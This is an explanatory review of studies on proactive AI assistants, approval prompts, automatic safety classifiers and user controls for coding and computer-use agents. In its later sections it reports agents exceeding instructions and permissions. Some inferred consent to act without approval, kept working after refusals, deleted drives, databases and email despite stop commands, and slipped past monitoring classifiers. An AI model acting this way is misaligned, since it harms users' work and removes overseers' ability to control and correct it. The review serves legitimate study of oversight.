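The two proactive versions could step in when the student finished a block of code, ran the program, pasted several lines, wrote a comment, kept some code selected for 15 seconds or did nothing for 30 seconds. The assistant's language model then determined whether it did. If the student ignored an offer that followed idleness or a selection, the assistant waited longer the next time.

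| | Prompt-only | CodeGhost | Codellaborator |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average time to interpret each AI response** | 34.5 seconds | 19.8 seconds | 18.7 seconds |
| **Felt disrupted** (1 to 7) | 1.6 | 4.6 | 3.8 |
| **Felt aware of what the AI was doing** (1 to 7) | 6.6 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| **Felt more like a tool than a partner** (1 to 7) | 5.7 | 4.2 | 3.6 |

Students needed much less time to make sense of each response when the agent offered help proactively, and several said they were tired of repeatedly prompting the version that waited for them to ask. Proactive help didn't detectably reduce the time they spent expressing a request or the time they took to finish a program, which averaged just under 17 minutes.

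But students rated both proactive versions as much more disruptive. With CodeGhost, they were also less aware of what the assistant was doing. One student found it chaotic not to see which part of the code the assistant had changed.

Codellaborator scored better than CodeGhost, the other proactive version, on both disruption and awareness, and Pu and colleagues conclude that the cursor and threads helped. That is plausible, but neither difference was statistically significant, so with 18 people they could be due to chance. Eight students said the agent's visible presence made its actions or intentions clearer, while four found the visible agent distracting.

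#### Which moments worked

The two proactive versions stepped in 398 times. Students used the help in 53% of cases and ignored or didn't notice it in 35%. In the other 12%, they stopped to look at it and found it unhelpful and disruptive.

Students engaged most often with help that came after they pasted several lines (73% of the time), wrote a comment (69%) or ran the program (67%). Comments also triggered many unwanted interventions, because some students meant them only as notes to themselves. Pasting code and running a program both complete a step and leave something definite to discuss, which fits Bailey and Konstan's finding about pauses. Finishing a block of code was also a natural pause, but students ignored about half of the offers that followed. Many of those messages were well timed but had little content, only acknowledging the new code and asking whether the student needed anything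 else.

Pu and colleagues treated 30 seconds without activity as a sign of low mental workload, but it was a bad signal because students said they were often thinking hard at those moments. An agent that monitors only keyboard activity could interrupt a clerk who has stopped typing to study an invoice, just as the clerk is about to notice that the delivery date is wrong.

Disruptions also varied with the kind of work. Eighteen came while students were writing planned code and only four while they were debugging, although debugging accounted for about a quarter of all interactions. Someone whose program has just failed usually wants help, and the failure is visible to the agent too, which makes this a convenient time to interrupt.

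#### A cursor is not a personality

The cursor and status bubble are a *presence indicator*, which shows where an agent is working and what it is doing. A presence indicator doesn't need a name, a voice or a character. Pu and colleagues told all three versions to behave like a friendly programming partner, so comparing CodeGhost with Codellaborator can't show whether a persona helps. The comparison also can't isolate the cursor's effect, because Codellaborator added the cursor, the status bubble, the threads and automatic sorting of old messages together, and any of them might account for the higher awareness ratings.

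Presence and persona overlap somewhat. Pu and colleagues deliberately made the agent select, delete and type text much as a person would. But students also rated CodeGhost, which had no cursor, as much more like a partner than the prompt-only version. One said that because it talked and checked in, "I maybe treated it more like an actual human." Speaking first may therefore encourage anthropomorphism on its own. If a company removes Nora's name but lets the accounting program send unprompted messages, people may still treat the program somewhat like a person.

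A presence indicator helps only while someone is looking. Codellaborator highlighted the code the agent had added, but the highlight faded after five seconds. That suits a programmer watching the screen, but a clerk who arrives the next morning would miss the highlight. For overnight work, the equivalent would be a lasting mark beside each field the agent filled in, identifying the document it used.

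#### What students lost

Half of the students came to rely on the AI to write the code while they reviewed it. Some enjoyed being free to think about the larger design. Six worried about relying on it too much, and some said they no longer understood their own programs. One felt less ownership the more proactive the assistant became, and another found the generated code "very convincing," which made it tempting to accept and move on.

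One student dealt with this by giving the assistant one instruction at a time and checking each result before going on. This restores some of the understanding people lose when they only supervise, but it requires much of the effort that proactive help would save.

Pu and colleagues didn't measure understanding directly. They also gave students tests for each program, so most mistakes that mattered for the task would have caused a visible failure. The awareness ratings only measure how well students thought they could follow the assistant, so they don't show whether students would have caught a silent defect. The programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* were usually confident about the defects they missed.

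### Learning when to step in

Horvitz's paper is still a standard starting point, and in a 2026 university lecture Mutlu calls it "the foundational framework for proactive intelligent systems." Designers now have more ways to choose when an agent should interrupt, from fixed schedules to models trained on people's activity.

The simplest approach is for the agent to make contact on a fixed schedule. In *Having Lunch Now*, Abbas, Wohn and colleagues (2026) gave 12 graduate students a conversational coach that checked in every morning to plan the day and every evening to review it. Over two weeks this produced 336 conversations. Students accepted some suggestions and negotiated others, but at times they resisted or stopped engaging. The coach was sometimes rigid, took its turn too early or promised too much. Even an agent that makes contact at agreed times can interrupt the user during a conversation.

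Other systems watch what a person does and decide from moment to moment whether to interrupt. Many use a large language model for this decision, which is slow and expensive. One desktop assistant checks every 15 seconds, usually only to decide whether to speak. *Do Proactive Agents Need an LLM to Decide When to Act?* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces this step with a much smaller model. It represents a person's activity as a network that links each event, such as an edit or a search, to the files, applications and web pages involved. It then predicts whether the person needs help and which items the help should concern. A language model writes a suggestion only if the smaller model predicts that help is needed.

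The small model takes about 11 milliseconds per event, and it improved the suggestions of all 14 language models that Liu and colleagues paired it with. Their F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, rose by an average of 16.7 points. On its own, Qwen3-8B offered help almost constantly, and only 15% of its suggestions were appropriate. When paired with the small model, it raised that share to 57% and missed few opportunities to help.

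When Liu and colleagues let the language models make a suggestion at every event but kept the information about relevant files, the average score fell by only 3.2 points. Knowing what the person was working on therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as knowing when to speak. This is consistent with the students ignoring well-timed messages that had nothing in them. However, another AI model assigned the scores, so they don't show how disrupted a person would have felt.

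The small model interrupts whenever it estimates the probability at 0.5 or higher, whatever the suggestion is about. Under Horvitz's rule, that threshold is right only if an unwanted suggestion is as bad as a missed one. The threshold may be reasonable for an assistant that only makes suggestions, because the person can ignore them, but it would be reckless for an agent that acts without asking. In the worked example, even the milder harm required a probability above 0.93.

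The data these systems learn from poses a harder problem. Liu and colleagues trained their model on examples in which help was called for or a person had accepted it, and LookOut learned from whether people went on to open their calendars. Both are good evidence of when people welcome help, but a check may be needed at other times. If the clerk accepts the match for the March chairs without noticing the dates, a system that learns from acceptance will count that as a success and become less likely to ask about the next invoice like it. A company could instead train the agent on matches that someone has rechecked by hand, so that it learns to ask about the kinds of matches it has got wrong.

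## Do approval requests work as oversight?

An *approval request* is a pause in which an agent asks a person to allow or refuse a proposed action. Approval requests are weak oversight in the form most coding agents use. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which only 13.6% of paid testers refused a clearly dangerous command. *Approval fatigue*, the decline in attention as requests pile up, is probably part of the reason, but most testers missed the command even early in a session.

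Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, now lets software do most of this checking. The software caught far more of the dangerous commands than the testers did. It also means that people know less about what their agents do and have less say in it.

### How an automatic check replaces the prompt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, edits files and runs commands on a programmer's computer. When it needs approval, it shows the proposed action, such as a command to delete a folder, in a *permission prompt* and waits. The programmer can allow the action, refuse it, or choose "don't ask again." A programmer can face dozens or hundreds of these decisions in a day, often in the middle of a project.

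In March 2026 Anthropic introduced an alternative called auto mode, which Willison (2026) described on launch day in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. A classifier, here a second language model that sorts proposed actions into ones to allow and ones to block, takes the programmer's place. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* sets out the steps:

1. Actions that only read or search files go ahead at once, as do actions that the user's own narrow rules allow.
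2. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because the programmer can review them later in the project's version history.
3. Most other actions, including shell commands, go to the classifier. A fast first pass errs toward blocking. If it flags an action, a slower second pass reasons through the case and decides.
4. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the decisions return to the person.

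The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision. A clerk who asks Nora whether the chairs are fine does hear the agent's explanation, which could lead the clerk to approve something they shouldn't.

The classifier's second pass means that fewer harmless actions are blocked, but more dangerous ones get through. In a test on 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's employees, the first pass alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two passes together blocked 0.4%. On 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped its instructions, the share that got through rose from 6.6% with the first pass alone to 17% with both. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something in the session as consent. For example,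 a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

Auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans in August. On October 22, Anthropic announced that it would become the default the following week in most other Claude apps on those plans. The August data cover only Claude Code, so they are weak evidence about agents that handle email or documents. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

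### What the testers missed

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfectly careful person would also approve 97% if that share of the proposed commands were safe. To find out whether people read the prompts, someone has to show them a command they should refuse.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. They knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Nothing dangerous would run whatever the tester chose. Anthropic also ran the classifier on the same commands. Its published totals imply this breakdown:

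| | Classifier blocked the command | Classifier allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 |

The classifier blocked 937 of the commands (89%), and the testers refused 143. The testers caught only six of the 116 commands that got past the classifier, so adding a person like them behind it would have helped very little.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation for the decline, but the mix of testers may also have changed. Testers who approve everything without reading get through more prompts, so they may have been overrepresented among the late cases unless the timing of the command was randomized. Fatigue can't explain why testers didn't refuse the other 83% or so of the commands early on.

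The experiment has other limits. Anthropic sells the product that performed better. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a programmer whose own database is at risk might read more carefully. The dangerous command was also planted and may have fitted the task less naturally than a real mistake would, so a real mistake could be harder for both people and software to catch. The classifier missed 11% of the planted commands, compared with 17% of the 52 real cases in the earlier test.

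Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in real use. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged for review in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. However, users chose their own mode, a model graded the harm, and flagged sessions aren't typical.

Neither result covers silent defects. The classifier screens for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. When the agent matches the second bill for the March chairs to the June order, it makes a mistake in a routine step that the clerk asked for. Those criteria provide no basis for blocking it.

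### Fewer requests in plainer words

People did much better in an independent experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 airport lounge pass, went beyond the assigned tasks. People who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of those seven actions.

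Several differences could explain the gap between that figure and 13.6%. Yan's requests described each action in everyday language, including the data, recipient or amount involved. There were only 18 requests, and more than a third were for actions outside the user's instructions. Some approvals may not have been mistakes, because a participant might have wanted the travel insurance the assistant offered to add. Participants did distinguish between actions. 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% let it post publicly that the user was traveling.

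A second group in the experiment saw only the requests that a model had flagged. The model flagged ten of the 18 actions, including all seven that overstepped. This group still approved those seven 46% of the time, compared with 40% in the group that decided on all 18. Showing people fewer requests therefore had no visible benefit in a session this short.

Programmers describe similar habits. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully and 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that stopping to read defeats the purpose, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something."

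Being careful with an agent's code doesn't seem to stop developers from approving its actions without close review. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of an agent's code, 61% still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%) than those who hadn't (43%), even after adjustment for how much they used agents. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that approving a familiar, low-risk action quickly can be sensible, so these figures don't show how many approvals were mistakes.

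### Why people reject plans but approve steps

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it starts work. Users reject 39% of plans, but only 3% of individual permission requests.

One likely reason is that people regard the plan as their decision and the steps as the agent's. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyzed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, and 20% of the execution decisions, such as which commands to run. Someone who has left the choice of commands to the agent may have no opinion on whether to approve the next one.

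Plans are also easier to judge than single commands. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, found that approval prompts for single commands dominate current products and give people the least information, often just the raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run `python3 setup.py`. The command looks routine, but approving it permits whatever code the script contains, and even a rested and attentive person can't tell what that code does without opening the file.

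In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who inspected an agent's changes line by line were less likely to approve four kinds of sensitive action without close review. Perhaps a visible change gives them something definite to check, though these developers may simply be more cautious.

However, the 39% counts disagreements, not errors caught. A user may reject a sound plan because they prefer a different design. Rejection rates also vary by product: *Waypoint* (2026) cites HULA, a deployed coding system whose users approved 82% of its plans. Approving a plan can even weaken later checks. In interviews that *Waypoint* summarizes, some experienced developers assumed that the agent had followed the plan so that they could review less code. Zhu and Cai also point out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch a wrong detail in an individual action.

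Plan review could still have caught the duplicate bill. Suppose the invoice agent proposes to match each invoice to an order "by supplier, item and amount." A clerk who has dealt with duplicates before might notice that the plan leaves out dates, and could add a sentence that would prevent every later duplicate of this kind. With step-by-step approval, the clerk would have to notice the problem on the one invoice in 48 where it occurs. But if the plan did include dates and the agent misread "March" as "May," the clerk would have to look at the invoice itself to catch the error.

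### When asking makes things worse

The first worked example of Horvitz's rule assumed that the person refuses every unwanted action, so asking about one scored −0.2, compared with −3 for taking it without permission.

Now suppose the person catches only 13.6% of unwanted actions, like Anthropic's testers. Asking about one is then worth

0.136 × (−0.2) + 0.864 × (−3) ≈ −2.62.

That is barely better than acting without permission. Asking about a wanted action still scores 0.8, so if *p* is again the probability that the user wants the action, the expected utility of asking is about 3.42*p* − 2.62. Doing nothing scores 0, so asking beats it only when *p* is above about 0.77. But acting, at 4*p* − 3, is the best choice whenever *p* is above 0.75, and doing nothing is best below that, so asking is never the best option. Subtracting the interruption penalty from the missed cases too would lower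 −2.62 to −2.79 without changing this conclusion.

This is only an illustration, because the scores are invented and the 13.6% comes from planted commands in a test. It also leaves out the value of what a person learns from being asked. With these scores, though, asking can't be the best choice at any probability unless the person catches at least a fifth of unwanted actions. Anthropic's testers caught less than that even early in a session, while the people who approved every action in Yan's experiment caught well over a fifth.

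The illustration treats attention as fixed. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models what happens if each request also uses some of it up. In this model, a program gives every proposed action a risk score. Actions below a threshold run automatically, and the rest go to a human reviewer. The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action after *ℓ* reviews is

*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*)),

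where *C* is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. If *C* is 25, the reviewer catches everything up to the 25th review, 80% at the 35th, and 20% from the 65th onward.

A high threshold lets dangerous actions run without review, while a low one fills the reviewer's time with harmless requests, so that a dangerous one may arrive when they are too tired to notice it. Turan ran the model on 125 coding actions, chosen to be hard to classify:

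| Reviews before the person tires (*C*) | Safest share of actions to send for review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the person reviews everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case Turan simulated, sending the person every approval request is less safe than sending about two-thirds or three-quarters of them. Turan assumed the decline in attention instead of measuring it in people, and states that the result follows directly from that assumption.

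Anthropic's experiment gives some reason to expect attention to decline, although its testers started far below the perfect attention assumed in the model. Sending fewer requests can still help at their much lower detection rates. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions, 10 of them dangerous, and a person catches 17% of the dangerous ones in the first 50 requests and 5% after that. If a filter sends the person only 20 actions, including eight of the dangerous ones, they will catch 1.4 on average. If the person reviews all 100, with the dangerous ones spread evenly, they will catch 1.1. Fewer requests are slightly better in this example, but most of the dangerous actions get through either way.

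### Do experienced users supervise better?

People may have found another way to supervise by letting the agent run and stepping in when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), published in February, examined how Claude Code users change with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of them. By 750 sessions, that had risen to more than 40%. Interruptions rose too, from 5% of turns among people with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped.)

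Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action to monitoring the work as a whole. That is plausible, since people who approve every step can refuse a bad one when asked to approve it and rarely need to interrupt. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. Anthropic notes that experienced users may take on harder tasks, which need more human input. Longer tasks would also give people more time to interrupt in each turn. And people who keep using an agent for 750 sessions may always have differed from those who gave up after 20.

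People don't always interrupt an agent because they are checking it carefully. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, they most often stepped in to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%). Others stopped the agent because it was slow or doing too much (17%), or because they had enough help to continue alone (7%). In a survey by Wu and colleagues, developers were more likely to intervene because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) than because it was about to run a risky command (34%). Monitoring may therefore keep the agent on the right task without replacing the safety check that approval was meant to provide.

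An interruption also shows only that the person noticed something. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the records don't show whether the person watched closely and found nothing wrong or wasn't watching at all. Researchers could test this by planting errors and checking whether people catch them.

Claude Code also stops on its own. It asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. In a sample of 500,000 completed turns, its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35%). It stopped to clarify a vague request in 13% of cases and to get approval or confirmation in 11%. These stops bring decisions to the attention of people who might not have been watching, but Anthropic cautions that the stops may not come at the right moments.

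### What people lose when the check moves out of sight

People who see a permission prompt at least know that something is about to happen, even if they approve it without much thought. In auto mode, an action that passes the classifier's check runs without a prompt. If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another route, so the person may not learn about the block either. One practitioner whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed found individual permission messages easy to understand but, after turning them off, was no longer sure what the agent was doing.

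A record of what the check allowed could restore some of this knowledge. In the same survey, 57.9% of respondents wanted persistent information or audit logs. Wu and colleagues found that only 20% of developers log or audit their agents' actions, so a log may help few people unless the product makes it easy to read.

People may also not know when software is deciding for them. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tested five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI in May and June 2026. The agents often left users to choose between frequent prompts and an automatic reviewer they had little control over. The Claude chatbot, when set to "Needs approval," created an email draft without asking. When the researchers asked why, it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. They found no way to make it always ask, short of blocking the tool entirely.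 OpenAI's Codex had a visible switch for automatic review, which was off by default. These products have changed since, but a setting that is supposed to require approval and doesn't always do so gives people a false idea of what they have approved.

People can keep some control by setting rules in advance. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* explains that a user's rules to deny an action, or always to ask about it, apply before the classifier does. Yan's experiment suggests that people may not use such rules to decide much in advance. A third group, of 35 participants, chose "allow," "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the overstepping actions they were asked about. Overall, they blocked about 40% of overstepping actions, roughly 20 percentage points less than people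 who had decided on every action.

Some members of that group joined after random assignment had ended, but the result was similar among those who joined earlier. Participants in all three groups reported a high sense of control, so this feeling did not indicate how much they had blocked.

Software that learns from people's approvals could further weaken their say. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or deadlines rather than a lasting preference. Refusals can be ambiguous too. After one of their interviewees refused several requests from Codex, it stopped asking but continued the task, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether its new approach respected those refusals. In auto mode, Anthropic instructs the agent not to work around a block, but the person usually isn't there to judge whether its new approach differs from the blocked one.

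## What lets people stop, correct and undo an agent's actions?

People correct an AI system's work faster with visible controls than with typed instructions, at least when they already know what is wrong. When people have been able to edit an agent's plan, they have fixed some flawed plans but made some sound ones worse. Stopping an agent can leave people unsure what it has already done, and they can undo its actions only if the software kept a way to reverse them.

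In the formula for uncorrected errors, these controls affect *c*, the share of noticed errors that a person fixes. The programmers who faced silent defects fixed 28 of the 32 they noticed, but they only had to change code on their screens. Errors are harder to fix when an agent has already deleted a folder or emailed a supplier.

Liang, Barik and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding User Experiences of Computer Use Agents*, reviewed eleven agents that operate a screen much as a person would. They list editing the plan, taking over, pausing and going back to an earlier step as separate controls. A product can offer one without the others, and a person can exercise each by typing or through something visible on the screen. For the invoice agent, the choices might look like this:

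| | Typed instruction | Visible control |
|---|---|---|
| **Changing the plan beforehand** | "Compare the dates as well." The clerk can ask for anything but can't see whether the agent will do it. | An editable list of steps. The clerk sees what the agent intends but has to notice what is missing. |
| **Steering during the work** | "Leave out the chairs from March." The agent may pick the wrong invoice. | The clerk clicks the invoice and removes it. This works only for items the designer made editable. |
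| **Stopping** | "Stop." The agent has to receive the message and obey it. | A button can end the process whatever the model does, but may not show which payments are ready. |
| **Restoring the earlier state** | "Put it back." The agent takes another action, which can also go wrong. | Undo brings back a saved version, if the software kept one. |

### Pointing instead of describing

Masson, Malacria and colleagues (2024) compared typing with pointing in *DirectGPT*, which applies Shneiderman's principles of direct manipulation to a language model. The user selects some words, code or shapes and types a short command such as "synonym." The program prompts the model to rewrite only the selected part and inserts the result in its place, so the rest of the document stays the same whatever the model writes. DirectGPT also has an ordinary undo button.

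Twelve people with experience of ChatGPT and programming each did 24 short editing tasks, half with DirectGPT and half with a replica of ChatGPT. Both tools ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Tasks took an average of 56 seconds with DirectGPT and 1 minute 57 seconds with the replica. People reached the three-minute limit in 8% of tasks with DirectGPT and 35% with the replica. They also needed about half as many prompts with DirectGPT.

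Participants also rated their results as closer to the target, at 4.84 out of 5 compared with 3.89. Masson and colleagues describe them as 25% more successful, but the 25% seems to be the ratio of these two self-ratings, not an independent grade of the edits.

The ratings showed no clear difference for code. Participants said code is easy to describe because they could refer to "the first inner for loop," while a word in a long paragraph or a circle in a drawing has no such name. Invoices have numbers, so the accounts clerk might gain less from pointing than someone editing an essay would.

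The chat version returned the whole text after each change, and one participant said it was "basically impossible" to check that nothing else had changed. People also found it much easier to recover from mistakes with DirectGPT. In the chat version, they had to ask the model to reverse a change, and the request stayed in the conversation, where it could affect later answers.

Typing was still useful for broad changes. When asked to put a whole passage into the future tense, everyone typed the request without selecting anything.

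GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and a current model would misunderstand fewer typed requests. The tasks also told people exactly what to change, so the experiment measures how well people correct a problem they know about. It can't show whether a clerk with better controls would find the duplicate bill.

### Editing the plan and sharing the work

When an agent shows its plan first, people can correct it before the agent acts. In *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025), the agent from Microsoft's trace studies writes its plan as a list of sentences, which the user can rewrite before pressing Accept. The user can later pause the agent or take over its browser.

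Mozannar and colleagues used a second language model to simulate a user, and report that its help raised the share of research questions the agent completed from 30.3% to 51.9%. The simulated user had a human-written plan for solving each question, and it supplied an answer itself when the agent gave none. The result shows what a well-informed helper could add, which may be far more than a busy person would.

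Twelve real people also tried the system. These were apparently the same sessions as in the first trace study, since the pizza and aquarium tasks match. People often edited the plan before the agent started, usually to add a preference, and several found that the agent followed the plan closely. It followed changes made during the work less reliably. Three people were disappointed that the agent hadn't incorporated their changes, and one said "it seemed like it had a set idea." Four wanted to correct a finished step and run the task again from there.

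*Cocoa* (2024) describes a system that puts an editable plan inside a researcher's own document, where the researcher can change the agent's intermediate results, rerun a step or take over a step. Sixteen researchers compared it with a chat window connected to the same agent. They found Cocoa easier to steer, with a median rating of 4 out of 5 compared with 3 for chat, and none rated chat higher. The two did not differ significantly in ease of use or in how useful the results were.

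The researchers spent 15% of their time with Cocoa editing the agent's results or doing steps themselves, compared with 3% of their time in chat asking for edits. They spent 34% of their time with Cocoa just reading the results, compared with 54% in chat. The paper interprets this as a shift from passive reading to active work. That may be good for research, but people also find errors by reading, and the study did not count errors.

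Seven of the researchers then used Cocoa for a week on their own projects. In the lab, most had handed every step to the agent, partly out of curiosity and partly for lack of time. During the week they kept more steps for themselves, especially strategic decisions and close reading of papers. A short test may therefore understate how much control people want.

#### When involvement helps and when it hurts

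*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested whether people's involvement produced correct outcomes. The study's 248 participants were in four groups, and each group did six simulated everyday tasks with an agent running on GPT-3.5. One group could edit the agent's plan, another could approve or correct each step as the agent carried it out, a third could do both and the fourth could do neither. The table gives the share of correct outcomes for three of the tasks and for all six together.

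| Task | No involvement | Steps only | Plan only | Plan and steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Exchange currency** (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| **Set alarms** (sound plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| **Plan a trip to Japan** (sound plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| **All six tasks** | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

The currency plan put two exchanges into one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of them. Splitting the step fixed this, but few people did it. In the alarm task, people who edited a sound plan often made it worse. In the trip task, the plan was fine, but the agent tended to choose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Checking each step clearly helped, although more than three-quarters of the people who did so still ended up with the wrong trip. Across all six tasks, neither involving people in the plan nor having them check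 each step made a clear difference.

Involvement also didn't help people judge what to trust. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, between 79% and 97% trusted each flawed plan, depending on the task and the group. Editing plans made the work more mentally demanding and frustrating.

Part of the harm may come from the experiment's unusual format, which required each main step to contain exactly one action with all its details. People deleted steps 394 times and added them 183 times, so some may have removed details the agent needed.

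Still, the pattern suggests when editing is worthwhile. Among people who also checked each step, editing raised success by 13 points on the currency task and lowered it by 7 on the alarms. Suppose every flawed plan were like the first and every sound plan like the second. If *q* is the share of plans that are flawed, editing would help overall only when

13*q* > 7(1 − *q*),

which means *q* has to be above 35%. Two tasks are too few for a reliable threshold, but the reasoning holds more widely. As agents improve and fewer plans are flawed, people who edit out of habit have more sound plans to spoil. An experienced clerk would probably spoil fewer invoice plans than these participants, who were online workers using an unfamiliar system.

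### What happened in 30 incidents

Experiments end before anyone loses real work. *Losing and Reclaiming Control* (Yan, 2026) instead reconstructs 30 episodes from public bug reports by users of Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In each, a coding agent had done something its user believed was off limits, or a control had failed when the user relied on it.

In 17 of the 30 episodes, the control worked as designed, but the user couldn't see what it covered. One Claude Code user kept safety rules in a project's subfolders. The rules loaded only when the agent opened a file with one specific tool, but the agent was editing files with shell commands. The agent corrupted a file, and the user noticed days later, after the damage had spread to the backups. In another case, a "demo mode" for screen sharing switched off a user's project permissions for three days while the product's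 diagnostic reported no problem.

Sixteen of the 30 people noticed only after damage had occurred. Five noticed after the action but before it had further effects, and nine noticed while it was under way. None noticed beforehand, but that was almost inevitable because Yan selected only cases involving an action or a change in the agent's controls with real consequences. Someone who spotted a dangerous command and refused it would not normally appear in the sample.

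#### After the stop

When people tried to intervene, they contained the problem fully in six episodes, partly in eight, and not at all in another eight. In the rest, the person did not try or the outcome is unknown.

One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" when the agent began making edits nobody had requested. The agent stopped editing but also treated "STOP" as a reason to reverse its changes, and it ran a command to do so without checking whether the user had unsaved work. A button that halted the process would have prevented the reversal but left the unwanted edits in place.

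Buttons failed in other ways. A Codex user stopped a stalled operation, and the next message restarted it. Another pressed Continue after a safety block and hit the same block, which appears 15 times in the logs. In a third Codex case, one part of the software made a change, but another part then reported an error and prompted the user to try again, which duplicated the work. In the accounting program, the same fault could cause a payment to be prepared twice.

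People who wanted to restore earlier work often had to find out which record was correct. After a shutdown and two restarts, one person's recent Codex conversation had vanished and an old checkpoint had appeared with a Continue button. The person didn't press it, because doing so might have repeated steps that had already had real effects. The Claude Code user with the corrupted file restored a backup, but this brought the corruption back.

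An agent can also destroy the means of recovery. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, describe a case in which Google's Antigravity agent set out to clear one project's cache but deleted an entire drive partition, using a command that bypasses the recycle bin. They argue that designers can't add reversal afterwards, because it depends on what the action left intact. This is a reason to choose actions that are easy to reverse, such as moving files to the trash instead of erasing them, or saving a draft instead of sending an email. The invoice agent's weekly batch works this way, since the clerk can remove a payment until Friday.

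### Why incident reports can't give failure rates

Wang and colleagues sorted 695 cases from two public databases of AI incidents into 12 overlapping categories. They counted 81 cases of "insufficient control" and 38 of "limited visibility", but these counts don't support the conclusion that control fails about twice as often as visibility.

Many of the 695 cases don't involve agents in the sense of systems that carry out several steps with limited direction. In 453 of them a person took part in each exchange, and these include chatbots and voice assistants. One case of insufficient control is an Alexa speaker that played loud music at 2 a.m. until the police unplugged it. Other categories also concern a person's ability to see, stop or undo:

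| Category | All cases | Cases in which the system led the work |
|---|---|---|
| **Insufficient control:** no easy way to pause, redirect or limit the system | 81 | 36 |
| **Limited visibility:** no way to tell what it is doing, has done or will do | 38 | 19 |
| **No timely intervention:** the problem is visible, but too late to prevent | 60 | 54 |
| **Failed intervention:** the person tries to stop it or hand over to someone else, without success | 42 | 17 |
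| **No effective repair:** nobody can reverse or put right the result | 42 | 20 |

The largest number in the last column is for problems that people saw too late. In one of these cases, a coding agent deleted a company's production database and its backups in about nine seconds, too fast for a stop button to help. The case of a director at Meta is more like a failed intervention. She watched an agent called OpenClaw delete her email in bulk, and it kept deleting despite her repeated commands to stop. By the time she reached her computer and ended the process, more than 200 messages were gone.

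Even these narrower counts aren't rates, because nobody knows how many tasks went well. The number of public reports depends on four things:

reports = tasks × share that fail × share of failures noticed × share of those reported.

Suppose two products each fail in 100 out of 10,000 tasks. People notice 60 of the first product's failures and 20 of the second's, and they report one in ten of those they notice. The first product gets six reports and the second gets two, so the second looks three times as safe only because people notice fewer of its failures. Background agents could look safer for the same reason, since people see less of their work and defects that nobody finds never enter a database.

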